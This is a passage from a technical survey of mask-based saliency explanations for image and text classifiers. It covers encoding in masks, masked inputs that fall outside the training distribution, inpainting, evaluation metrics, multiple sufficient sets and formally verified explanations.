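A mask can also show real evidence but leave out the region that made it relevant. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, model this with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. A masker that may keep only one feature can use $c$ to select whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label depends on, while leaving out $c$ itself.

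| What the mask keeps | Accuracy if the predictor can use the choice of features | Accuracy from the kept values alone |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ | 90% | 70% |
| Always $a$ | 70% | 70% |
| $c$, and $a$ or $b$ depending on $c$ | 90% | 90% |

In the first row, 20 points of accuracy come from what the choice reveals about $c$. $c$ matters for every input, but the map never shows it. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. A jointly trained masker would mark only the scan or the X-ray.

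Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. A mask that keeps the set $S$ encodes the label $y$ if the masker's choice of $S$ is informative even to someone who already knows the values in $S$:

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{masker chose } S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

ROAR does not detect this kind of encoding. Once the chosen feature is removed, the remaining two contain no information about the label, so the incomplete mask gets a perfect score. EVAL-X does better because only a mask without encoding can get its highest possible score. But this guarantee fails when the masker is allowed to keep only a few regions. In the example, the encoding mask has an average log-likelihood of −0.44 (higher is better), compared with −0.61 for always keeping $a$.

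REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it chose the relevant animal picture in every image and never the colour. They propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts 20 times an estimate of the extra information in the choice of patches. The subtraction lowered the encoding mask's score from −0.41 to −0.87, below the −0.61 of a mask that always kept the same patch. The estimate comes from trained models, whose errors can lower the score of a mask that doesn't encode or leave encoding undetected.

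In text classification, a method can also score well while using nothing about the model except its predictions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) picked words from film reviews by how strongly they were associated with the label the model had predicted. With ten tokens, the independent evaluator reached 83.7 percent accuracy, high enough for the selection to pass as free of encoding.

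*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found that the masks of ordinary saliency methods, like those of trained maskers, can encode information that a retrained model can use. Its tests used small artificial datasets built from logical rules. The result is unsurprising, because any search uses the whole input to choose its mask. The encoded information inflates a score only if the scoring model has learned to use it. The original classifier has not, so running it on the masked photo is a safer test than retraining. Phang and colleagues, however, trained their pool of classifiers on the masker's own masks, so the classifiers could have learned a code, and ROAR might not reveal it.

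Even without a code, a masker can overstate the evidence if it knows which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55 percent chance of readmission, but leaving out "denies" could raise that to 80 percent. Dabkowski and Gal's loss rewards such omissions, since $-\log f(x_m)$ keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, however unsure the classifier was about the whole photo. Rewarding masks that reproduce the original probabilities would avoid this.

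### Models that explain themselves

Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train the classifier itself to output a mask. In their method, sufficient subset training, one network produces both a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels with at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network then classifies a second version of the image in which only those pixels are certain to stay unchanged. The loss is

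$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi L_{\text{size}}.$$

The faithfulness term penalises a different prediction on the second version, and the size term penalises large masks. When $\xi$ was close to zero, the network kept the half of the pixels that its random starting weights had selected. Half the pixels were probably enough for the prediction, so choosing others would have barely reduced the faithfulness penalty.

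For ImageNet, Bassan and colleagues used an adversarial attack on the hidden pixels instead of replacing them with grey or blur. The attack changed each hidden pixel by at most 0.12, in whatever direction was most likely to change the prediction. They counted a mask as faithful if the prediction stayed the same. The "gradient search" in their comparison is Fong and Vedaldi's mask optimisation.

| Method | Input kept | Faithful masks | Time per photo |
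|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 seconds |
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 seconds |
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 seconds |
| Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 seconds |

The new method is far faster, but the speed came with a 4.7 percent loss in accuracy. It isn't clearly better on the other two measures. It was faithful 3.6 percentage points more often than Sufficient Input Subsets but kept three times as many pixels, so it may just be a different compromise between size and faithfulness.

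The first three methods also explained a different model from the last: they explained a normally trained classifier, while the last explained a network trained to resist the attack. This network might keep its prediction more often regardless of which pixels the mask protected. Running the first three methods on this network, or protecting the same number of random pixels, would separate the quality of the masks from the robustness of the model.

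Faithfulness here is also measured with an attack. A successful attack proves that a mask is not sufficient in this sense, but a failed one may have missed a change that would alter the prediction, so the true rates could be lower than those in the table. Much smaller adversarial changes usually fool normally trained ImageNet classifiers, so it is surprising that 77 percent of predictions survived with only about 75 of 50,176 pixels protected, and the attack may have been weak.

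The pixels outside the 0.46 percent still showed most of the picture, so the figure does not mean that the network can recognise a photo from about 230 pixels on a grey background. On handwritten digits, masks from Sufficient Input Subsets passed the attack test for 98 percent of images, but only 46 percent preserved the prediction when Bassan and colleagues set the hidden pixels to zero. Their own method kept 1.4 percent of the image when they trained it against the attack and 23.7 percent when they trained it with the hidden pixels set to zero.

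Training with zeros also makes the mask's outline visible to the network, so the network could learn to encode the label in that outline. The mask would then preserve the prediction, but only because the network decodes the label from the outline. The mask would not show how the network classified the complete photo, which contains no such outline.

### Why the explanation doesn't carry over to the original model

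Suppose every dog in the training photos stands on grass. The original classifier recognises dogs by their faces, a retrained one recognises them by the grass, and both classify every test photo correctly. A perfect search on the retrained model returns the grass, which correctly explains that model but not the original. Equal accuracy, or even identical predictions on all available photos, doesn't show that two models use the same features. In the ImageNet experiment accuracy fell, so the two models must have disagreed on some photos.

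Training the second model on the original's outputs instead of the true labels makes the two models agree more often but leaves a similar problem. Puli and colleagues distinguish explanations of the data, which show what predicts the label, from explanations of a model, which show what predicts the model's output. But a region can predict the output without influencing it. If ears and snouts always appear together, the second model can predict the original's output from the ears even if the original uses only the snout.

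The objection doesn't apply if the self-explaining model replaces the original, because its masks then describe the model that makes the decisions. Someone auditing a classifier already in use can't replace it, and has to test any mask from a retrained model on the original classifier.

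## How to tell search error from other causes of a misleading map

Suppose two methods explain the same prediction for the photo of the two dogs. One map keeps A and E (half a face and the grass), and the other keeps C and D (a whole face). One search may have failed, or the methods may have used different replacements. The score used to judge the maps may also favour one of them, or the photo may have more than one correct answer. A few extra runs of the model usually narrow down the cause.

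Scoring both masks in the same way shows whether a search fell short, just as it does for two runs of one optimiser. Here, AE scores 0.3 and CD scores 1. If the methods used different replacements, such as grey and blur, scoring each mask with both replacements takes four runs of the model.

| Result for two masks of equal size | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One mask scores higher with both replacements | The other search fell short |
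| Each mask scores higher with its own method's replacement | The replacement |
| Both masks reach the threshold with both replacements | Both answers are correct |

*One Explanation is Not Enough* made this kind of comparison on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, dividing each into 49 patches. It counted the photos for which ten patches preserved at least 90 percent of the classifier's confidence. Beam search found ten such patches for about 80 percent of photos, but the top ten patches in maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS were enough for only about 50 percent. So for at least 30 percent of photos, ten patches were enough but each of these two methods ranked the wrong ones highest. Not all of these failures are search errors, because Grad-CAM doesn't search for a small set and I-GOS searches for regions to delete rather than regions to keep.

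### Why masked inputs are off-distribution

A classifier learns from whole photos, so its training barely constrains its output for a photo that is three quarters grey. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares 15 image classifiers using ReX, a tool that looks for small sets of pixels sufficient to produce the original label. ReX divides a photo into four random parts, tests every combination of them, and subdivides the parts in combinations that preserve the top label. After 20 rounds, it ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. The average set covered between 5 and 25 percent of the photo, depending on the classifier.

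Classifiers with small sets do not necessarily rely on less of the photo. Kelly and colleagues point out that virtually every image ReX tests is off-distribution, and that the size of the set seems to indicate how well a classifier copes with such images. A classifier that handles blank areas badly needs more of the photo before it gives the right label, even if it uses the same evidence as the others.

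Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem using a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The explanation method replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different random seeds, both give "awful" a 95 percent probability of being negative. If the first copy gives the mask token 50 percent and the second gives it 90 percent, the word's importance, measured as the drop in probability, is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the copies may agree on every real word.

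Critics of masking often object that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is nothing to separate, since replacing words in the input did change that model's output. They object instead that part of the map reflects the model's starting weights and random seed, while readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

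### Why a stronger search can make this worse

A mask's score depends on both the content it hides and the unfamiliar shapes and colours it creates. The search maximises this score, so it favours masks whose shapes and colours happen to raise it.

Suppose the hidden content has no effect, and the odd reactions are normally distributed across masks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 10 masks then gains about 0.08 on average, the best of 1,000 about 0.16, and the best of a million about 0.24. As the search tries more masks, the search error shrinks, but the map becomes less informative about the photo.

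One way to check for search error is to score the selected mask with a replacement that the search never used. This is a better test than repeating the original replacement, because the model would react to that in the same way each time. If the model's odd reactions to the two replacements are unrelated, the advantage that the mask gained from the first one disappears, whereas an effect of hiding the original content should largely remain.

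Searches that try to destroy a prediction are more prone to artefacts than searches that try to preserve one. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, found more artefacts in deletion masks, especially when they filled the hidden pixels with an average colour. They suspect that deletion is easier because it succeeds if the mask raises the probability of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, while a preservation mask has to support one particular class. Many adversarial examples also work by raising the probability of another class.

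### Training the model on masked inputs

If masked inputs cause problems because they are unfamiliar to the model, training the model on them could help. Hase and colleagues tested this on text classifiers in 2021. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5 to 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

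The first experiment measured how much accuracy BERT lost when random words in its input were hidden. Training on masked text made the model up to 22.9 points more robust and almost erased the differences between ways of replacing the words. Without that training, the differences were large. On film reviews, for example, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token.

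When random search selected the words, the training also lowered comprehensiveness, an explanation score that measures the confidence lost by removing those words, on all five datasets in the main comparison. The largest drop was 24.2 points, on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The next table compares this drop with the effect of using a better search.

| BoolQ comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
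|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Training with masked text | 31.6 | 47.8 |

The better search adds about 17 points in the first row and 16 in the second, so its advantage doesn't depend on the masked texts being unfamiliar. The training lowers the score by about 25 points with either search. Someone who saw only the scores 72.8 and 31.6 could not tell how much of the difference came from the search.

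According to Hase and colleagues, the fall happens because off-distribution inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. The BoolQ scores fit this explanation. The ordinary model's confidence in the original answer fell by 72.8 points, to an average of at most 27 percent, so it tended to switch to the opposite answer once the words were gone. The model trained on masked text kept at most 52 percent, which is close to an even split between the two answers. Switching could be reasonable if the rest of the passage supported the other answer, but missing evidence should more often move confidence toward 50 percent.

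This evidence concerns text. As with self-explaining models, the retrained model may rely on different words from the original, so its explanations don't carry over to a classifier already in use.

### Filling the gaps with plausible content

The alternative is to leave the model alone and make the masked images look normal. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, has a generative model $G$ fill the hidden regions to match what is still visible. The score of a set $S$ becomes an average over possible fillings,

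$$f_G(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim G(\cdot \mid x \text{ on } S)}\big[f(m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r)\big].$$

FIDO gives each cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5. It draws a batch of binary masks from these probabilities, uses $G$ to fill in the hidden cells, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. After 300 batches, which take about a minute, the probabilities form the saliency map.

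Agarwal and Nguyen measured how thoroughly different replacements remove an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photos, filled the hole and had a classifier predict the species.

| What fills the bird's outline | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original photo | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur leaves evidence behind. In another test, on 2,000 photos from two collections, blurring the entire photo still left an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class. Noise has the lowest figure, but this doesn't make it the best replacement, because strange inputs also lower accuracy. For example, when a sliding 53-pixel grey patch lay completely outside the box around the object, it changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04.

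Inpainting also improved the deletion scores (lower is better) of all three methods that Agarwal and Nguyen modified. On ImageNet, LIME's score fell from 0.136 to 0.117 and the sliding patch's from 0.200 to 0.177. The deletion test set pixels to zero, so the inpainting maps did not gain an advantage from being tested with the same replacement used to make them.

The main objection is that an inpainter may restore the evidence that the mask hides. Suppose the inpainter completes any face in the dog photo that is half visible. Keeping A alone then scores 1, because the inpainter redraws B, so the smallest sufficient set shrinks from two regions to one. Destroying the prediction now requires hiding all of A, B, C and D, instead of just half of each face. The classifier hasn't changed, so these results depend on the inpainter as well as the classifier.

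Defenders can reply that the average above is meant to work this way. Half a dog's face tells a viewer what the other half probably looks like, and hiding B while A is visible does not remove that information. Chang and colleagues count it in their inpainter's favour that the classifier's confidence stays high after the inpainter fills randomly hidden pixels. This is a good argument if the question is how much information the visible regions contain. But if an auditor wants to know which pixels the classifier needs, a region that the inpainter can redraw will wrongly look dispensable.

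When using an inpainter, Chang and colleagues prefer the preservation game because deletion produces more artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer the deletion game because their inpainter, which FIDO also uses, learned to fill holes in a scene. When they gave it only a bird and asked for the background, it added feathers and beaks. Their deletion method beat FIDO on the deletion score, 0.131 to 0.164 (lower is better), but that test favours methods that play the deletion game. Newer generators probably add fewer of these artefacts, but they should also be better at reconstructing a hidden face, so better image generation doesn't remove the objection.

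The experiment in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) holds the mask fixed, which rules out search error. The researchers outlined the harbour seals that a detector had found in 44 drone photos and had Stable Diffusion, a current type of generator, replace them with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the photos (82 percent). When the researchers asked for boats in the same outlines, the detector found no seals in 26 (59 percent).

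The generator produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 photos, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. However, they also report two nearly identical boats, and the detector labelled one as a seal with a confidence of 0.45 but did not label the other. A single inpainted image is therefore weak evidence about a region. The study used only one random seed, and filling the region several times with different seeds would show how much the result varies.

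Realistic replacements can also reduce accuracy more than other replacements do. In Hase and colleagues' text experiments, averaging over plausible words suggested by a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best replacement did. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether an input is off-distribution, because a fluent substitute such as "great" for "terrible" can reverse a review's meaning while staying in-distribution.

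### When the metric is at fault

Insertion and deletion scores also depend on the replacement, so changing it can change how two maps rank even if the maps stay the same. Poolpol and colleagues designed their breast MRI study to measure this. They trained a classifier to distinguish malignant, benign and lesion-free scans, using 792 of 1,022 scans for training and 116 for the tests. They computed maps with seven methods, none of which searches for masks, then removed patches in steps of 5 percent using four replacements: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computation.

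| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358. These values are close to one third, the confidence expected from random guessing among three classes. Black patches apparently ruined the prediction wherever they were placed, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a good map from a random one. Scoring a random ranking is therefore an easy way to check any metric. If the random ranking scores as well as the maps, the metric can't be used to determine which map is more faithful.

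The best method also changed with the replacement, but this is weaker evidence because Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM never differed by more than 0.010, which is within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking because it leaves the other pixels unaltered and separates the methods best. The first reason is stronger, since a biased test can also separate methods clearly.

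Poolpol and colleagues also found that it was unfair to compare Grad-CAM, which produces a separate map for each class, with attention-based methods that produce the same map for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the two attention-based methods at 0.407 and 0.413. Grad-CAM's original lead came largely from using maps specific to one class.

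### Grading a method by the score it optimises

A metric computed from only the map and the model can also serve as a search objective. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call this property solvability. For a sentiment classifier, they used beam search to search for a word ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The resulting ranking scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for a random ranking.

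One of their examples is completely circular. Deletion rank correlation measures how closely the order of the importance scores matches the order of the drops in output when each word is hidden alone. Occlusion uses those drops as its importance scores, so it gets a perfect result by definition, even for a model in which words matter only in pairs.

Zhou and Shah also point out that anyone can invent a metric that ranks a favourite method first, for example by measuring how close other maps come to that method's map. They still defend direct optimisation, arguing that researchers who believe a metric measures quality should search for the best map under it instead of hoping another method scores well. Their beam search did well on average on metrics it had not optimised and on tests with known answers, and they found no strong evidence that it exploited odd reactions of the model.

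Their argument holds for comparing searches, because when two methods have the same objective, the one with the better score searched better. But the score can't show that the objective was the right one. Checking that requires a test that played no part in the search, such as a different replacement, the opposite game, or a model with a planted cue whose location the researchers know. For example, TRACE's rankings were optimized for insertion, and they improved on insertion but became worse on deletion. Chang and colleagues' test of FIDO wasn't independent of the search either, because it used the same inpainter. They concede that this may have favoured FIDO, but note that versions with two other context-based fillings also beat grey, blur and noise in that test.

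### A penalty for oversized masks

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map can mark most of an image without scoring worse. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows two maps of a handwritten digit that both score 0.889 on insertion and 0.164 on deletion, although one marks 25 percent of the image and the other 89 percent.

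Their proposed metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), turns the map into a mask by keeping every pixel above a threshold. A base score rewards the mask if the model predicts correctly from the marked pixels and fails on the rest, and if accuracy rises quickly as the marked pixels appear and falls quickly as they disappear. The final score is

$$\text{MSI} = \text{base score} - \text{fraction of the image marked}.$$

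The two maps have nearly equal base scores, but the smaller one gets an MSI of 0.617 and the larger one −0.019.

The penalty corrects a weakness, but it makes the result depend on choices that the older scores avoid. Squaring all the values in a heatmap keeps their order but moves a pixel from 0.6 to 0.36, below a threshold of 0.5. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI. The subtraction also counts one percent of the image as equal to one percentage point of the base score. If a classifier needs 80 percent of a photo, a faithful map receives a large penalty.

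Singh and colleagues also trained a network called LAX to produce maps with a high MSI, using a loss that approximates the metric. On the digits, LAX scored 0.582, against 0.128 for the best competitor. That comparison is circular because LAX was trained for a high MSI, but it also had better insertion and deletion scores on the digits, which its training did not target directly. On the small CIFAR-10 photos, its insertion score was better than Grad-CAM's (0.739 against 0.637), but its deletion score was clearly worse (0.581 against 0.384). They take this as a sign that the photos contain several informative regions. That is plausible, and searching for a second sufficient set among the unmarked pixels would test it.

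MSI doesn't fully solve the problem of multiple answers. If either of two regions is enough for a prediction, a mask that keeps one leaves the other visible outside it. The model then predicts correctly from either part alone, so this component of the base score is zero even though the mask solves the preservation game perfectly.

### When both maps are right

A map from the preservation game and a map from the deletion game can differ without either being wrong. In the five-region model, keeping only A and B preserves the prediction, and removing A and C destroys it. If keeping more regions never lowers the score, a set that preserves the prediction and a set whose removal destroys it must share at least one region. Otherwise, removing the second set would leave the first intact, and the prediction would survive. If two such maps don't overlap, then either at least one fails its own test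 or keeping some regions lowers the class score with this replacement.

More than one set can pass both tests. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls the smallest such sets complete explanations. The two dogs have four, each made up of one whole face and half of the other: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD.

The number of correct answers can be enormous. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image is green. In a completely green image, any half is an irreducible sufficient set. If the image has 49 patches and the classifier requires 24 green ones, there are about 63 trillion such sets. The paper also proves that the general form of this number, $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, is the maximum for $n$ regions.

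For real photos, researchers usually count sets that don't overlap. The average of about two from *One Explanation is Not Enough* is uncertain for two reasons. Its beam search found an average of 1.72 sets per photo when it kept three candidates and 1.87 when it kept 15, so a wider search might have found more. The paper also reports that 79 percent of photos had only one set and 15 percent had two, which implies a lower average, closer to 1.2.

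Chockler and colleagues reran that search on 3,923 ImageNet photos and compared it with their own method, MULTEX, which ranks the pixels as ReX does. MULTEX then places a circular window at a random position and enlarges or moves it until the classifier recognises the class from the window alone. It then discards unnecessary pixels and looks for other windows. The table gives the percentage of photos by the number of non-overlapping sets of pixels found for the classifier ResNet-50.

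| Sets found | Beam search, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% | 8% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| 4 or more | 5% | 4% | 47% |

With the 90 percent requirement, MULTEX found more than one set in 48 percent of photos and beam search in 30 percent. Part of this difference arose because beam search was limited to a 7 by 7 grid of regions. Beam search still found five or more sets in a few more photos than MULTEX did, so neither method finds them all. The definition of "sufficient" matters even more. When the masked photo only had to keep the same top label, at any confidence, MULTEX found more than one set in 92 percent of photos. However, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* used ReX, which can also return several sets, and found no images with more than one explanation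 in its medical datasets.

A single map can hide a defect in the classifier. In one photo that ResNet-50 labelled "racket", MULTEX found two sufficient sets that included part of the racket and one that consisted of part of the player's shorts. The shorts alone gave the label a confidence of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for each of the other sets. An auditor who saw only a racket set would have missed this. All three values are low, though, so it would be worth testing the shorts with a different replacement for the hidden pixels before concluding that the classifier is defective.

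*One Explanation is Not Enough* tested whether seeing several sufficient sets helps people predict a classifier's behaviour. Its structured attention graphs start from up to three such sets and show how the confidence changes as patches are removed one by one. Sixty students answered ten questions about which of two partly hidden versions of a photo would get the higher confidence. Students given the graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those given I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those given Grad-CAM heatmaps. The graphs had an advantage because they display confidences for partly hidden photos, but the students with heatmaps still scored close to the 5 expected from guessing.

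### What one run can confirm

With a fixed replacement, one run of the model shows whether a mask preserves the prediction, however the mask was found. The result should include the model's confidence, because a mask can keep the top label with a confidence of only 0.25. If the replacement is random, as with an inpainter, the check requires a sample of runs and gives an estimate. Kelly and colleagues say that the sets ReX finds are guaranteed to be sufficient for the chosen replacement, but are only approximately minimal.

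Nothing comparable exists for the claim that no smaller mask works. Suppose a search returns 8 of 64 regions after testing a tiny fraction of the smaller masks. A second model could give the same output on every mask the search tried, but recognise the dog from one smaller mask the search never tried. The search would return the same 8 regions for both models, and the claim would be false for the second. More runs reduce the number of untested masks, but the argument holds as long as one smaller mask remains untested.

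Claims about individual regions have the same asymmetry. The mask AB leaves out C, and adding C to it does not change the score. Yet two other runs show that C matters, because D alone scores 0 and C with D scores 1. Proving that a region never matters would require comparing the outputs with and without it for every combination of the other regions, which takes 16 comparisons in the five-region model and about nine billion billion for a photo with 64 regions.

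## Explanations checked by proof

Some claims about a saliency map cover more inputs than anyone could test by running the model on each one. Verification software works from the network's weights and can prove claims about infinitely many images, such as that the prediction stays the same however certain pixels change within a given range.

### Bounding the output over a range of inputs

The simplest verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. The network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether the second and third inputs are a sufficient set, the verifier replaces the first with the range from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The verifier uses the ranges of all the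 hidden neurons to calculate ranges for the outputs, which are 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These don't overlap, so class 2 wins for every value of the first input.

If the ranges do overlap, the test is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that varies from 0 to 1. Their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives a range of −1 to 1, because the calculation ignores that the neurons always have the same value.

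Tighter methods track such relationships. The most thorough verifiers also split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU unit is on or off, and bound each case separately. With $k$ undecided units there can be $2^k$ cases, so users set a time limit. A query can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input that changes the prediction) or a timeout.

### EVA

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, use such bounds to make a heatmap. Their method, EVA, considers the set $B$ of all changes $\delta$ that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. If $c$ is the predicted class, the largest lead that any other class can gain over it is

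$$AO(B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c} \big[f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

A verifier computes an upper bound on this number, $\overline{AO}(B)$. The score of region $u$ is $\overline{AO}(B) - \overline{AO}(B_u)$, where $B_u$ contains only the changes that do not alter $u$. A region therefore scores high if keeping it unchanged makes the prediction much harder to change.

On images of handwritten digits divided into a 12 by 12 grid, EVA's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.089, against 0.185 for the best of the other methods tested. Its insertion score (higher is better) was 0.736, against 0.633. Making 500 maps took 1.3 seconds.

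The tighter verifiers were impractical for ImageNet photos. Fel and colleagues therefore sampled altered versions of each photo, recorded the range of values in a late layer of the network, and computed bounds only for the layers after it. This took about 65 seconds per photo and lost the guarantee, because the samples can miss extreme values. The method had the best insertion score in the comparison, but only slightly (0.289, against 0.285 for the next best), and four methods had better deletion scores.

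Even the version with a guarantee doesn't give exact scores, because the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on the true difference. If the true leads are 2 and 1, the region's score should be 1, but bounds of 5 and 1.5 would give it 3.5. The choice of verifier therefore affects the map. With the same network and allowed changes, the insertion score for the digits fell from 0.736 to 0.588 when Fel and colleagues used simple ranges instead of their tightest bounds.

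With exact bounds, EVA would still protect only one region at a time. Suppose it allows any of the regions in the five-region model to be hidden. The score can then fall to 0 even when A, B, C or D is protected. Only protecting E raises the lowest possible score, from 0 to 0.3, so an exact EVA map would mark only the grass.

### The elimination loop

A verifier can also build a sufficient set. The procedure comes from work on logical explanations, including Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. *VeriX* (2022) applies it to image networks, with a limit on how much each pixel may change:

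1. Start with every region fixed at its original value.
2. Let one more region vary, together with those already freed.
3. Use the verifier to determine whether any allowed combination of values changes the prediction.
4. If none does, leave the region free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Repeat until every region has had its turn.

This takes one query per region, so 64 queries for 64 regions. If the verifier answers every query, the result is irreducible. To see why, suppose the loop keeps region C because of a counterexample that changes C and some regions freed earlier. Regions freed later can still take their original values, so the counterexample remains valid, and the final set would be insufficient without C. The same is true of every other region in the set. Any smaller set inside the final one leaves out at least one of these regions, so it is insufficient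 too.

The argument only works if freed regions can return to their original values, which a single fixed replacement doesn't allow. With such a replacement, the loop keeps both regions in the earlier example, where the model requires A and B to be both visible or both hidden, although keeping neither would also be enough.

If the claim covers both the original values and the replacement, keeping neither region is no longer sufficient, because one could have its original value while the other has the replacement. The loop still keeps both regions, and that set is now irreducible.

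The loop can also free several regions in one query. If the verifier proves that ten regions can vary together, that query replaces ten single-region queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) combines these group tests with single-region tests and reuses the case splits from earlier queries.

### Irreducible sets and smallest sets

The result depends on the order in which the loop visits the regions. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues obtained sets averaging 153 pixels when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when they visited the pixels in image order. The smallest possible sets average at most 153 pixels, so the sets obtained in image order were at least 78 pixels too large on average.

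Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, also computed the smallest sets for a simpler kind of model, boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On German credit data, irreducible sets had 9.0 features on average and the smallest sets had 6.3. On four other tabular datasets, the difference was at most 0.8. When an existing explanation for the German data needed repair, finding an irreducible set took about 8 seconds and finding a smallest one took about 63.

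Bassan and colleagues (2026) can sort the features of the neural additive models described earlier by how far each can lower the output. A binary search then finds how many of the top features are necessary. With 30 features, this takes about five queries to the full model instead of 30, plus queries to each feature's small network, which take less computation.

On breast cancer data, finding a smallest set took 36 seconds, while the elimination loop took more than 630 seconds and returned larger sets. On home-equity credit data, the smallest sets averaged 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 for the loop with its better ordering, but they took longer to find, at 318 seconds against 250.

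### Reaching larger networks

The queries take most of the time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* shortens them by testing a smaller network first. It builds this network by merging neurons that behave alike and widening the output ranges to allow for the resulting error. These ranges always contain the original network's output, so a set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

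If the small network fails the test, the method runs the original network on the counterexample. If the prediction changes there too, the region stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the method repeats the test with a larger network. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time.

| | Handwritten digits | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
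|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time per image, original network | 3.5 minutes | 31 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| Time per image, merged networks | 2.0 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, original network | 409 of 784 | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, merged networks | 204 of 784 | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |
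| Anchors' sets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Sufficient Input Subsets' sets that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. If the loop reaches the time limit, the set it returns is sufficient but may contain pixels the loop hasn't tested yet.

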